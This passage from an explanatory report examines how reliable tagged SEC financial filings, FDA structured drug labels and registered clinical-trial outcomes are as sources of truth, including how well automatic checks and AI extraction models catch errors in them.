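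The obvious substitute for tagging is to make the model quote its source, as Nandula did. Each answer had to include a page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed this check at the first attempt. In 57 percent of them, the model had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and in another 30 percent it had taken a figure from the wrong column of the right line. For example, when asked about a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives, one model quoted the correct line but picked −2,874 from its four figures instead of 3,145.

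Nandula could identify these mistakes automatically because the companies' tags gave the correct answers. Letting the models try again when an answer failed the quotation check raised accuracy slightly but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. On the second try, a model could find and quote a line that contained its wrong number. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units. This might work without tags, but the checking program would have to interpret the table itself to work out which heading belongs to which figure.

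Checking is still useful even when models read documents well. A model that is right 99 percent of the time gets about 100 figures wrong in 10,000, and the user doesn't know which. Comparing its answers with the tags could find many of these errors with little effort. If companies saved money by no longer tagging, users would need a second AI system or a person to reread the reports.

Still, tags can check only some answers. Of the 420 financial-statement items in NumTrace, 104 had to be calculated from other figures, so a program checking them needs the right formula as well as the right figures. Zhu and colleagues warn that a missing tag does not prove that a company withheld a figure. In Turner's Amazon example, the missing tag would be a good reason to doubt the AI's answer, but someone would still have to read the report to be sure. If a company has chosen the wrong tag or scale, the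 program may reject a correct answer or approve one that repeats the company's mistake.

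## Do automatic checks catch the errors that matter? The record of tagged company accounts

Automatic checks are good at catching a tagged figure that contradicts another figure in the same filing or is wildly implausible, but much worse at catching a believable figure that is wrong. The number of errors they find in SEC filings has fallen in recent years, but that count excludes the errors they miss.

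### How a tagged figure goes wrong

Sign errors often come from copying a number exactly as it appears on the printed page. If Northfield Tools spends $20 million buying back its own shares, its cash-flow statement shows the amount in parentheses because the money went out. But the standard tag for this item already means "payments", so the correct entry is a positive 20 million. A preparer who enters −20 million has recorded that the company received money for buying its shares. Wrong negative values are among the most common problems in filings, according to XBRL US.

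Scale errors can be far larger. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported a public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) of $800 million in its readable report and $8 billion in its tagged data. According to a notice republished by XBRL US (2025), SEC staff who checked public float in annual reports for 2024 found a company that had tagged $78 million as $78. Even with Inline XBRL, if someone tags the "78" in "$78 million" without setting the scale to millions, software records $78.

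The staff also found correct amounts with wrong dates. A company must measure its public float on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, but some had tagged the figure with the last day of the fiscal year. If the share price had halved between those dates, a program reading the tag would report twice the true year-end value.

Choosing the wrong tag is easy because the taxonomy is so detailed. The Journal of Accountancy reported more than 50 tags for interest income and more than 20 for cash and cash equivalents. Romanek's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* gives the example of a company that tags stock-based pay, a non-cash expense, as a general expense. Companies in the SEC's voluntary program often repeated such mistakes because they used their first tagged file as the template for later ones.

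An unnecessary custom tag can hide a correct figure from software that searches by standard tags. If Northfield creates a tag called "ToolSales" for what the taxonomy calls revenue, a program that collects every company's revenue will find none for Northfield. Mike Starr, the chairman of an XBRL US committee, called unnecessary custom tags a major reason investors and data firms still processed the data by hand (XBRL US, 2016). Custom tags made up 17 percent of all tags in 2024, down from 18 percent the year before, according to SEC figures cited by XBRL US (2025). These percentages are not error rates, because the SEC allows a custom tag when the taxonomy has nothing suitable.

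Broken arithmetic is the easiest error for software to find. If Northfield tags total cash as $100 million and the parts add up to $95 million, something must be wrong, though the check can't show whether the error is in the total or the parts. Untagged figures may be the hardest errors to find. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner* reports that one of the most common complaints in the SEC's letters to companies about their filings is that a company left some or all of its data untagged.

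### What the error studies counted

Before tagging became compulsory, three accounting researchers compared the tagged files of 22 companies in the SEC's 2006 pilot with the same companies' annual reports. NC State's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* says they found multiple errors in signs, amounts, labels and classification, and that one company had reported millions as billions. A commentator for Gilbane, a technology consultancy, thought these findings were a misplaced warning. He argued that the pilot had no rules for catching such errors, whereas the compulsory system had hundreds and would reject almost all of them.

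The first compulsory filings soon tested that prediction. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined those from 400 large companies. In a quarter of them, at least one total did not match the sum of its parts. The main cause was that filers mishandled the taxonomy's assumptions about debits and credits, which produces sign errors like the one in Northfield's buyback. EDGAR had accepted these filings despite its hundreds of rules.

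Five years later, scale errors were still the most common problem in an informal check by Calcbench, which sells data drawn from XBRL filings. Its co-founder told Compliance Week (2015) that many companies seemed unaware of the problem and so were not checking for it.

Academics have also compared the tags with commercial databases. Penn State Smeal's *New format leads to enhanced interpretability and consistency of financial data* reported that more than 90 percent of the data items from commercial providers differ from the XBRL data. The research behind this figure mostly doesn't attribute the differences to carelessness on either side, so the figure isn't simply an error rate.

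Du, Huddart and Jiang (2021), in *Lost in Standardization*, compared tagged accounts with Compustat, a widely used database from S&P Global, for 19,615 company-years between 2012 and 2018. Compustat's staff read the filings, without using the tags, and fit the figures into the database's own categories to make companies easier to compare. The two sources differed significantly on most of the detailed items checked, though not on total assets, and the gaps were larger for companies with unusual or complicated accounts.

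Du and colleagues then tested whether the gaps mattered. Accruals are, roughly, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash, and earlier research had found that companies with low accruals later earn higher stock returns. They sorted companies into fifths by accruals, once using the tagged data and once using Compustat, and about 32 percent of the stocks landed in a different fifth. The low-accrual fifth beat the high-accrual fifth by 0.67 percent a month with the tagged data and by 0.30 percent with Compustat, and the Compustat margin was too small to distinguish from chance.

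This is good evidence that tagged accounts are usable in bulk, because random tagging errors would normally weaken a pattern like this. The result also held when the researchers removed filings with flagged errors in the relevant tags, and when they added the relevant custom tags. But they could remove only filings whose errors automatic rules had found. A comparison with Compustat can't show how common the remaining errors are, because a difference may come from Compustat's categories, a mistake by its staff or a mistake by the company.

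Around 2020, 34 percent of the most recent SEC filings had at least one error, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*. The figure came from the Data Quality Committee, a body that XBRL US set up in 2015 to write free validation rules. Many of the errors were minor.

A quarter of filings had errors in 2010 and a third did in 2020, but these figures don't show that tagging got worse. For the 2010 figure, Debreceny and colleagues tested only whether sums added up, and only at very large companies. For the 2020 figure, the committee applied a much longer list of rules to companies of all sizes.

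The share of filings with an error also depends on how long the filings are. Suppose each filing has 1,000 tagged facts and every fact has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong. The share of filings with at least one error is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 34 percent when *p* is about 0.0004, or one wrong fact in 2,400. If filings doubled in length and preparers were just as careful, the share would rise to 56 percent. Real errors cluster, so the true numbers would differ, but someone who needs a single revenue figure faces a far lower risk of error than 34 percent.

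The newest detailed counts give errors per rule for the first half of 2024. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) reports that the rule on custom tags for basic and diluted earnings per share found the most errors, 3,257, followed by a rule on the layout of cash-flow statements, with 2,542. The five rules that found the most errors accounted for 10,583, over 35 percent of the total, so all the rules together found at most about 30,000. The committee reported that errors had been falling over the previous four years.

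The number of errors per rule depends heavily on which rules are new. XBRL US (2024) reports that four rules accounted for more than 53 percent of all errors in the last quarter of 2023, and that all four tested whether companies had adopted recent guidance on arranging their tags. Only one of the four was still among the five rules with the most errors in the first half of 2024. To get a more precise denominator, the committee plans to count the filings that pass each rule as well as those that fail.

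### Did free rules cut errors by 64 percent?

A company's tagged file goes through three layers of checks, which XBRL US describes as steps in preparing a filing:

1. Software tests the file against the XBRL standard itself. A figure with no period attached fails here.
2. Software applies the SEC's technical rules, which determine whether EDGAR will accept the file.
3. Software applies the Data Quality Committee's rules, which look at the content. They flag a negative number where only a positive one makes sense, for example, or a tag that the taxonomy has retired.

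The committee's rules exist because a file could pass the other two layers and still contain many mistakes. Several filing agents and software companies agreed in July 2015 to fund the rules, according to XBRL US (2018). One funder, Workiva, later told the SEC that nobody can audit tags. The first rules took effect on January 1, 2016, and that May the committee announced that they had reduced errors by 64 percent.

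The committee counted the errors that its first rules found in all companies' filings for the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. From one year to the next, errors fell by 70 percent at the largest companies and 60 percent at smaller ones. The committee did the measuring itself, and its funders sell filing software and services, so both had reasons to want a good result. But the figure would be hard to invent, because anyone can apply the rules to public filings.

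The announcement credited the fall to companies "using" the rules, but the figure covers all filers, as the committee's XBRL US results page also shows. It does not compare companies that used the rules with companies that didn't, so better software and another year of practice could account for some of the improvement. But if many companies ignored the rules, the average would understate the benefit to those that used them.

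Later evidence makes it more likely that the rules caused much of the drop in errors. Negative-value errors were high in the first quarters of 2014 and 2015, then much lower in the first quarters of 2016 and 2017. If practice alone had gradually reduced errors, the drop would probably have begun earlier. Errors also fell as EDGAR adopted the rules in yearly batches, and a general improvement in tagging would explain that timing less well.

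The 64 percent also covers only the data that the first rules could test. In July 2016 the committee was preparing a second set of rules, which would have flagged potential errors in more than 800,000 data points over the previous year, according to CFA Institute's *DQC Continues Quest to Improve Data Quality* (2016). Some of these may have been false alarms. Even so, companies were fixing the errors that the first rules tested for while many possible errors of other kinds remained in their filings.

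This also explains why the count of negative values rose again in the first three quarters of 2017, after the committee had added rules for more tags that should not be negative. Suppose a set of filings has 100 errors that the rules detect and 300 that they don't. Companies correct 60 of the detected errors, so the official count falls from 100 to 40. If a new rule then detects the other 300, the count rises to 340, although the actual number of errors has fallen from 400 to 340.

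The list of rules keeps changing. In October 2016 there were twelve, covering more than 3,000 tags (XBRL US, 2016). By March 2025 the committee had published 160 (XBRL US, *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff*, 2025). It approved eleven more that October, and another eleven went out for public comment in May 2026 (XBRL US, 2026).

Some changes reduce the count instead. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee October 15, 2025 Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the committee narrowed several rules, at least one of them because it was producing false positives. Members also noticed that a company amending an old filing can trigger rules that did not exist when it first filed. A fair comparison over time would therefore apply one fixed list of rules to every year's filings.

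Companies can still ignore the results. The SEC accepted a first group of the committee's rules in 2021, and EDGAR's 2025 set included 60 of the 160, but EDGAR only warns the company when a filing breaks one. Blocking every flagged filing would be risky because a rule can flag accounts that are unusual but correct. Campbell Pryde, the head of XBRL US, recommends that the SEC wait a year before adopting a new rule so that such cases can be found. In Pryde (2024), his own account of the program, he also warns that an error found before a rule takes effect does not necessarily mean the filing is defective.

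By the committee's counts, most of the cash-flow layout errors in 2024 came from clients of one service provider, whose name the committee passed to the SEC. This could make the errors easier to correct, since one call to the provider might fix hundreds of filings. Until then, the errors do not cancel out in training data, because they have a common cause.

### Why consistent mistakes pass

A balance sheet has to satisfy one equation: assets equal liabilities plus equity, the owners' share. Suppose Northfield has assets of $500 million, liabilities of $300 million and equity of $200 million. Here is what an arithmetic check would make of four versions of these figures:

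| What the preparer enters (in dollars) | Does the sum hold? | Are the figures right? |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000,000 = 300,000,000 + 200,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 500,000 = 300,000,000 + 200,000,000 | No | No |
| 500,000 = 300,000 + 200,000 | Yes | No |
| 480,000,000 = 280,000,000 + 200,000,000 | Yes | No |

The check catches a scale error in one of the three figures but misses the same error in all three. If *A* = *L* + *E*, then *kA* = *kL* + *kE* for any multiplier *k*, so no sum within the balance sheet can reveal that someone has divided every figure by a thousand. The last row shows that errors of the same size on both sides also cancel. The check can miss a wrong tag too. If Northfield swaps the tags for its inventory and its unpaid customer bills, the total doesn't change.

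A rule can catch a consistent scale error only by comparing the figures with something else. The committee approved a rule for scaling errors across a whole statement, effective December 2024. A year later it added one for public float, which the SEC had complained about in 2019. Under XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), a small company's float is flagged if it is below $1,000 or above $250 million, with an exception for some companies with low revenue. For other companies, the rule flags a float below $1 million or above $10 trillion, or one above $2.5 billion if revenue suggests that the company is much smaller.

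This rule would catch the $78 float, but it would catch the $8 billion one only if the company's revenue looked too low for that value. It would also pass some figures that are a thousand times too small, such as $50 million entered as $50,000 by a small company or $5 billion entered as $5 million by a large one. Tighter limits would catch more of these errors but would also flag more companies whose size really is unusual. According to XBRL US, another of the committee's scale rules reports an error if one of two share figures is more than 100 times the other. An extra zero would therefore not trigger it.

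Comparing a filing with the company's previous one would catch many more scale errors, since real revenue rarely falls by 99.9 percent in a quarter. It would miss a mistake that was also in the previous filing, which is quite likely when preparers reuse old files. A program could also check each tag against the words "in millions" on the readable page, and recent AI models seem to read well enough to help.

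What the rules do find is mostly about structure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FINAUDITING*, collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024, in order to build a test for AI models. The nine commonest types made up 60 percent of the messages:

| What the rule found | Messages | Share of all 4,545 |
|---|---|---|
| Two related tags arranged in the wrong order of rank | 570 | 12.5% |
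| An item in a financial statement that belongs to no calculation | 386 | 8.5% |
| A negative value where a positive one belongs | 368 | 8.1% |
| A breakdown that uses an unsuitable category | 313 | 6.9% |
| A total that does not match its parts | 260 | 5.7% |
| An item in the wrong part of the cash-flow statement | 219 | 4.8% |
| Faulty tagging of concentration risk, such as reliance on a few customers | 217 | 4.8% |
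| A breakdown by location with only one location | 208 | 4.6% |
| A breakdown that disagrees with the main statement | 202 | 4.4% |

Of these types, only negative values, totals that don't match, and breakdowns that disagree with the main statement are direct evidence of a wrong number. These three types account for 830 messages, or 30 percent of those in the table. The others concern how a company arranged its tags. The amounts in a badly arranged breakdown may all be correct, but the arrangement can still mislead a program that relies on it, for instance by making the program count the same sales twice. The 4,545 messages about 372 companies don't give an error rate, because the data don't show how many filings passed the rules.

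The structural errors seem to do investors little harm. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, Foshag (2025) compared annual reports that broke the committee's rules with reports that did not. He found no sign that the errors widened the gap between better- and worse-informed investors or made share prices slower to reflect new information. Investors may be ignoring the tags, but Foshag thinks the more important reason is that the errors are only weakly associated with a material loss of precision in the figures investors care about.

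His result counts against the SEC's use of rule violations as its main measure of quality. It is weaker evidence that tagging errors in general are harmless. The reports that broke no rule could still contain plausible wrong figures, in which case he was comparing two groups that both had errors. Mistakes that do little harm in a market can also cause problems in an AI system. Analysts who follow a company know roughly what it earns and will ignore an absurd number, but a program that collects figures from thousands of companies may accept it.

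The benchmark built by Wang and colleagues can't show whether AI could find mistakes that the rules miss. Its answer key comes from the messages the rules produce, so a model would get no credit for spotting a wrong tag that the rules missed. The 13 models tested were also poor at reproducing what the rules had found. When asked to list the wrong tags in part of a filing, the best model named at least one of them in only 12 percent of cases. The strongest general models in the test were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so current models may do far better.

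XBRL International concedes in *Making a difference* that such rules "cannot detect all errors", though it considers them very good at catching inconsistencies and implausible data. By September 2024, the committee's rules covered 10 of the 14 issues that the SEC had raised in its published reminders to companies. But when a wrong tag is well formed and plausible, someone generally has to compare it with the accounts to find the error. According to XBRL US (2026), the SEC's inspector general is evaluating whether the office that runs EDGAR does enough to promote the reliability of filings, and expects to report in fiscal year 2027.

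### Stricter entry for banks and in Europe

American banks have filed their quarterly Call Reports, which cover their financial condition and income, in XBRL since 2005, as Du and colleagues note. Every bank fills in the same numbered items, so it doesn't have to search a taxonomy of thousands of tags and can't invent its own. The system also tests the figures at submission, and a bank has to correct broken arithmetic and explain unusual values before the regulators will accept its report. The SEC, by contrast, accepts a company's filing and sends the company a warning.

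This design removes needless custom tags and should remove most totals that don't add up. Bank staff still have to judge which item a loan belongs under. The design would suit ordinary companies less well, because a bank, an airline and a toolmaker have different things to report, and a single form would force some of them to put figures under unsuitable items.

The SEC later noted that after the 2005 switch to XBRL, the share of bank reports that failed to fully meet the filing requirements fell from 30 percent to zero. A regulator that rejects every report that breaks its rules will have no such reports among those it accepts, so the zero shows that the rejection process works. Rejecting reports is useful, since thousands of known errors remain in the SEC's database where it only issues warnings. But a bank that consistently reported the same wrong amount would still have passed.

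Europe relies more on people to check tags. Listed companies there may create custom tags, but they generally have to link each one to the nearest standard tag, so a program can at least identify the kind of figure. Auditors also give an opinion on whether the tagging follows the rules. This addresses the main weakness of automatic checks, because an auditor can compare a tag with the accounts and see that it is the wrong one.

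Early European filings nevertheless had scaling errors and problems with custom tags, according to CFA Institute's *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021). The institute, a professional body for investment analysts, wanted the tags audited in both Europe and the United States because investors use the machine-readable data as well as the human-readable text. The German companies that want to abolish tagging complain that audit firms interpret the same tags differently. If they are right, an audit will catch a figure that is a thousand times too large much more reliably than it will determine which of 50 interest-income tags a company should have used.

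None of this evidence shows that banks' or European companies' tagged figures are more accurate than those filed with the SEC. Banks' filings face stricter rules on submission and European companies' filings get a second review, and there are good reasons to expect each safeguard to reduce certain errors. To measure the difference, the same reviewers would need to take a random sample of filings from all three regimes, compare each tagged fact with the readable report, and count the errors per thousand facts.

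## Does an official record match what it describes? The case of structured drug labels

A reviewer can settle most questions about a tagged figure by reading the company's report. Drug labels need more checking, because a label file can match the approved text word for word and still be wrong about the drug. Researchers have compared labels with one another and followed them over time, but few have directly measured errors in the files. Nobody appears to have published a sampling audit, in which people check a random sample of label files against the approved labels and count the mistakes.

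### Which faults the FDA's system catches

The label file for a hypothetical blood-pressure tablet with 5 milligrams of active ingredient has coded fields for the ingredient, strength, dosage form, package size and manufacturer. The product also has a National Drug Code (NDC), a number that identifies the company and the product. Companies must fill in many of the fields from official lists of terms, which cover even color, shape and flavor, according to the FDA's *Structured Product Labeling Resources*. The rest of the label is prose and tables under coded headings, so a program can look up the strength directly but has to interpret the text to determine whether the tablet causes dizziness.

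The checks mostly concern the coded fields. Here is how the tablet's file would fare under the rules in the FDA's *Content of Labeling/Product Data Elements SPL Technical Errors Training eBook*, an older manual for companies:

| Fault in the file | Do the rules catch it? |
|---|---|
| A strength of zero, or a strength without a unit | Yes |
| An ingredient name that does not match its code | Yes |
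| A product code in the wrong pattern | Yes |
| A package size that differs from the last filing under the same code | Yes |
| A strength of 50 mg instead of 5 mg in a product's first filing | Not if the coded fields agree with each other |
| A side effect missing from the prose | No |

The FDA explains in its *Structured Product Labeling (SPL) Implementation Guide with Validation Procedures* (2023) that it words the rules so that a computer can apply them. This favors questions with a definite answer over those that need a pharmacist's judgment.

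The coded part of a file can also contradict its prose. Furman's *Public Health Significance of High-quality Registration and Listing Data* quotes a warning letter in which the FDA told a company that its label and electronic listing disagreed. The file had presumably passed the automatic checks.

A rule can even give companies a reason to enter something false. A file must name a manufacturing site unless it gives a source, which for a repackaged drug is the original product's code. The FDA tells companies in its training manual not to avoid this requirement by entering their own product's code as the source. Another rule now rejects files in which the product and source codes are the same, but a company could still enter some other product's code.

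### Approved labels, submitted labels and generic copies

The FDA keeps the approved version of a prescription label in a separate database, Drugs@FDA, and lists several ways the file a company submits may differ from it. The file may use a different term for the dosage form, give the wrong date for the product's first sale or add a distributor's name. If the difference is a new warning still under review, the submitted label may be the better guide to the drug. An audit that counted every difference as an error would therefore penalize some companies for warning people early.

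Generic drug labels can also be checked against the brand's, because the law requires them to match, with a few exceptions such as uses still under patent. In a study announced by the Indiana University School of Medicine (2012), Jon Duke and two colleagues used a program to find the side effects listed in each of 9,105 label files. Among drugs with more than one manufacturer, 68 percent had labels that disagreed. About 78 percent of generic manufacturers had labels that differed from the brand's.

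Most of the gaps were small. For the median drug, the label with the most side effects listed two more than the label with the fewest. The mean gap was 12, because a minority of drugs had very large gaps. When the researchers read the labels of the 25 drugs with the largest gaps, they found missing tables, outdated reports from after the drug went on sale, and formatting problems.

The program was 94 percent accurate in an earlier test, according to the Indiana University School of Medicine. Its mistakes probably don't explain most of the disagreement, since it should make the same mistakes on identical texts. But a formatting problem could make the program miss a side effect that a doctor would see, so the 68 percent may overstate how many labels would mislead a human reader. The 68 percent is arguably still the relevant figure for an AI dataset, because that also depends on software reading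 the file.

Duke proposed a central list of side effects, maintained independently of the manufacturers, that every label for a drug would refer to. This would remove the disagreements between labels, but any mistake in the list would affect all of them.

Generic labels can also agree with each other while all being out of date. A generic manufacturer normally waits for the brand's label to change. The FDA once proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen warnings on their own, then dropped the proposal. RAPS's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Generic Label Changes* points out that generic labels can become "frozen in time" if the brand leaves the market while the generics stay. Every copy would then match the last approved text, and a comparison like Duke's would find nothing wrong.

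### Product codes and obsolete listings

The NDC Directory, the FDA's public list of product codes, used to be very unreliable. KFF Health News' *FDA Drug Directory Contains Inaccuracies, HHS OIG Report Says* reports that an inspector general's review found 123,856 entries in the directory in February 2005. About 34,200 of the drugs listed were no longer on the market or were there by mistake, and about 9,200 others were missing. Most of the problems arose because companies had not filed what the law required. Companies did not yet have to file listings in the SPL format, and the inspector general later reported that the FDA had acted on the recommendation to improve the directory.

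More recent figures measure the FDA's clean-up work, not the error rate. In fiscal year 2022, when about 144,000 drugs were listed, the agency inactivated 21,440 listings because nobody had certified them as current or they named an unregistered factory, according to Furman. It also sent 212 letters about inaccurate or incomplete data. Many of the inactivated listings probably described discontinued products accurately, and the letters cover only the faults that the FDA found and pursued.

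A faulty entry removed from one database may remain in another. Hussain (2023), in *Data Removals and Flags*, explains that the FDA removes an entry from the NDC Directory if the company ignores a request to correct it, but removes data from DailyMed, the public label website, for "egregious errors". Anyone building a dataset from DailyMed therefore needs to check the status flags as well as the labels.

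The most expensive known example of an obsolete label involves Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, whose drug plans may pay only for prescription drugs. When a brand-name drug switches fully to over-the-counter sale, its generic versions must also switch or leave the market, but some manufacturers kept selling theirs as prescription-only. The FDA's data still listed these generics as prescription drugs, and Medicare's administrators used those data to decide which drugs the plans could cover. From 2021 to 2023, the plans paid $587.7 million for five such drugs, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Oversight Did Not Prevent Medicare Part D Sponsors From Making* (2026).

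Almost all of the money went on generic versions of Voltaren, a skin treatment for arthritis pain. The brand switched to over-the-counter sale in February 2020, but eight generics were still on sale as prescription drugs in 2023. The FDA's records were accurate in that these products did carry prescription-only labels, but the labels were legally obsolete. Checking the records against the packaging would have found no error.

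The FDA relied on manufacturers to certify their listings each year and on competitors' complaints to learn that a label was obsolete. In December 2025, it gave generic manufacturers six months to update their labels after a switch. HHS OIG also blames Medicare's administrators for not setting a date after which plans should refuse to pay.

### How long new risks take to appear

Some dangers are too rare to show up in the trials before approval. The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the United States in April 2004. The FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury in January 2006, and the risk was added to the label's warnings that June, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. For 26 months, the file could have matched the approved label exactly and still lacked a warning that patients needed. Twenty-one of those months passed before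 the FDA's advisory.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* shows a similar pattern in 13 warnings about especially severe reactions. The warnings reached the label a median of seven years after approval. In ten of the 13 cases, though, the warning came the same year as the first published report of the reaction or the year after. Faster label updates would have helped somewhat, but most of the delay was in discovering and reporting the harm.

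Estimates of the delay vary with the drugs researchers choose. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018. About 69 percent had at least one safety-related label change after approval, and among those with a serious safety event, the first came after four years on average. In testimony published by the consumer group Public Citizen, Zieve cites a 2013 article by FDA staff and academics that found much longer median delays of 10 years for boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, and 13 years for contraindications, which describe who should not take the drug. These results are compatible because the 2013 article included changes made up to 63 years after approval, while half of the rare-disease drugs had been observed for less than seven years.

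Labels for new cancer drugs change especially often. Of 37 targeted cancer drugs in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 14 gained at least one boxed warning after approval. An AI dataset built from the drugs' first labels would have omitted some of their most serious risks.

### What it means for a label to list a side effect

Drug labels are partly negotiated. *Achieving synchrony* describes safety updates as involving "negotiations between companies and regulators" and notes that different regulators may interpret the same data differently. The FDA approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year, but how its panels weigh the evidence is undocumented, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. Readers usually can't tell whether a label lists a side effect because of a large trial, a handful of case reports or legal caution.

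Labels deliberately include reactions that the drug may not cause. After a drug goes on sale, doctors report problems in patients, many of whom are old, ill or taking several other medicines. *The SIDER database of drugs and side effects* explains that companies typically add these reactions in a separate section of the label, even when the link to the drug is doubtful. This is sensible in a document meant to warn people, but it becomes a problem when a dataset records every listed reaction as "this drug causes this effect".

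The same medicine can have very different lists of side effects in two countries. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* compared the official information for 40 drugs sold in both the United States and Denmark. Of 4,003 listed reactions, 47 percent were consistent, 39 percent appeared only in the American text, and 8 percent appeared only in the Danish one. The rest appeared in both, but with different frequencies. The drugs presumably affect Danes and Americans in much the same way, so most of the disagreement must come from how people write the labels. American companies may list more reactions because patients can sue them for failing to warn, as in *Wyeth v. Levine*, though the comparison doesn't test this.

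The European texts are also an imperfect standard. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* reports critical differences between the original product's official information and the generic's for more than 60 percent of the 31 medicines analyzed.

### Labels as ground truth for AI

Suppose a drug causes 20 side effects. Its label lists 15 of them, plus 10 that patients would have had without the drug. An AI system that extracts all 25 gets a perfect score against the label, but 40 percent of its answers are wrong and it has missed a quarter of the drug's actual side effects. Datasets built from labels can therefore measure only how accurately a system extracts what the labels say.

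Even reading a label is hard enough that experts disagree. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset that the FDA and the National Library of Medicine built to develop and test extraction software. Four people, two of them physicians, worked on the labels of the 200 most recently approved drugs. For each section, two of the four independently marked the side effects, then reconciled their differences. All four settled any disagreements that remained. They worked without software suggestions. Such suggestions might have led them to overlook side effects that the software missed.

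The annotators had to decide what each mention of an illness meant. For example, the label for the arthritis drug Simponi Aria mentions acute liver failure but attributes it to the drug's class rather than to Simponi Aria itself. Before the annotators reconciled their differences, their agreement averaged 74.9 percent on the first 100 labels and 85.5 percent on the second 100. At 75 percent, two annotators who each marked 100 reactions would have 75 in common.

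The finished dataset contains 5,098 distinct reactions, matched where possible to a standard medical vocabulary. Some matches were approximate, as when "flexor tendon ruptures" became "tendon rupture", and 73 reactions had no equivalent. The work is careful by the standards of AI datasets, with a stated method and a published rate of agreement. But the dataset covers only drugs that were new in 2015, so it provides little information about old generics, whose labels may have the problems Duke found, such as missing tables and outdated reports.

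Larger datasets depend on software trained on these 200 labels. OnSIDES, a database of side effects from several countries' labels, had more than 3.6 million pairs of a drug and a side effect by February 2024, from 47,211 American labels. Its language model decides whether a medical term in a label is a side effect of the drug or an incidental mention. The developers tested the current model both on labels held back from the original 200 and on 30 other labels, according to Tatonetti Lab's *OnSIDES-BERT*:

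| Section of the label | F1 score, original set | F1 score, 30 other labels | Share of side effects found, 30 other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 0.942 | 0.847 | 82.5% |
| Warnings and precautions | 0.880 | 0.756 | 72.5% |
| Boxed warnings | 0.901 | 0.736 | 58.2% |

The model did worse on every section of labels from outside the original set. It missed about four in ten of the side effects in boxed warnings, where omissions matter most, although 30 labels may contain too few boxed warnings for a precise estimate. Differences in how the annotators worked may also explain some of the drop. The developers were right to publish this second test, because a user who saw only the first would expect a much cleaner database.

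FDA researchers found that an answer key made from drug labels goes out of date when the labels change. In *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, to decide from current labels whether 211 drugs can injure the liver. Its answers differed from a classification that experts had made from labels years earlier on 14 drugs. For four of those drugs, the model's answer was correct for the current label, which had changed since the experts' classification. Ketamine's label, for instance, gained a section on liver injury in 2021.

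The researchers counted those four answers as correct, along with three others that the label's text supported, which raised the model's F1 score from about 0.96 to 0.98. A review limited to disagreements can only raise a score, and they don't report a similar review of the 197 drugs on which the model and the experts agreed.

The study also left out 76 drugs from the original list because they had been withdrawn or discontinued and their labels were no longer in the FDA's search tool. Some drugs leave the market because they damage the liver, so a test limited to current labels may lack some of the most important cases.

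In another test, Wu and colleagues asked the model to list every side effect in the text of the 200 annotated labels. Its F1 score was 0.83 when the wording had to match the annotators' exactly and 0.91 when a language model judged whether two terms meant the same thing. The second method was lenient. It counted "injection site reaction" as a match for "infusion-related reaction", although an injection site reaction is usually local soreness or swelling and an infusion-related reaction can affect the whole body. When the newest labels replaced the annotated ones, the more lenient score fell to 0.86, partly because the new labels included side effects missing from the old answer key, such as anaphylaxis for the anthrax drug raxibacumab, and partly because the right label was not always retrieved.

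Newer models will probably make fewer reading errors, but more careful reading can't recover a side effect that no label mentions. Such gaps matter because researchers use the extracted data for more than search. *DrugCombo*, a tool for designing early trials of cancer-drug combinations, draws on side effects that a language model extracted from labels. Its developers built their own extraction system partly because SIDER, a widely used database of side effects, had not been updated since 2015. Any serious risk discovered after that date is missing from SIDER, and a model trained on it would learn to treat the drug as free of that risk.

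Keeping the date of each label makes such data much more useful, because a researcher can give a prediction system only what was known at approval and check whether it predicts the side effects added later. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* used the original label and a later version for each of 54 drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The later label is an imperfect answer key, since a system that correctly predicted a harm nobody had yet recognized would presumably be marked wrong.

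## Do researchers report the outcomes they registered? Outcome switching in clinical trials

Researchers often report a different primary outcome from the one they registered, and they seldom tell the reader. Studies typically find this in about a third of trials. Many of the changes are small, and some are improvements. But a switch can make a treatment that failed its main test look successful, and neither a doctor nor an AI system that reads only the journal article would notice.

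### How a failed trial can report a success

Suppose researchers test a new blood-pressure drug against a placebo. Before the first patient enrolls, they register one primary outcome, the change in systolic blood pressure after 12 weeks. They also measure nine other outcomes, including kidney function, cholesterol and headaches. Blood pressure turns out no better with the drug than with the placebo, but kidney function is better, with a p-value of 0.03. This means that if the drug had no effect on the kidneys, chance would produce a difference at least this large 3 percent of the time. The researchers write an article that presents kidney function as the main outcome and mentions blood pressure only in a late table, or not at all.

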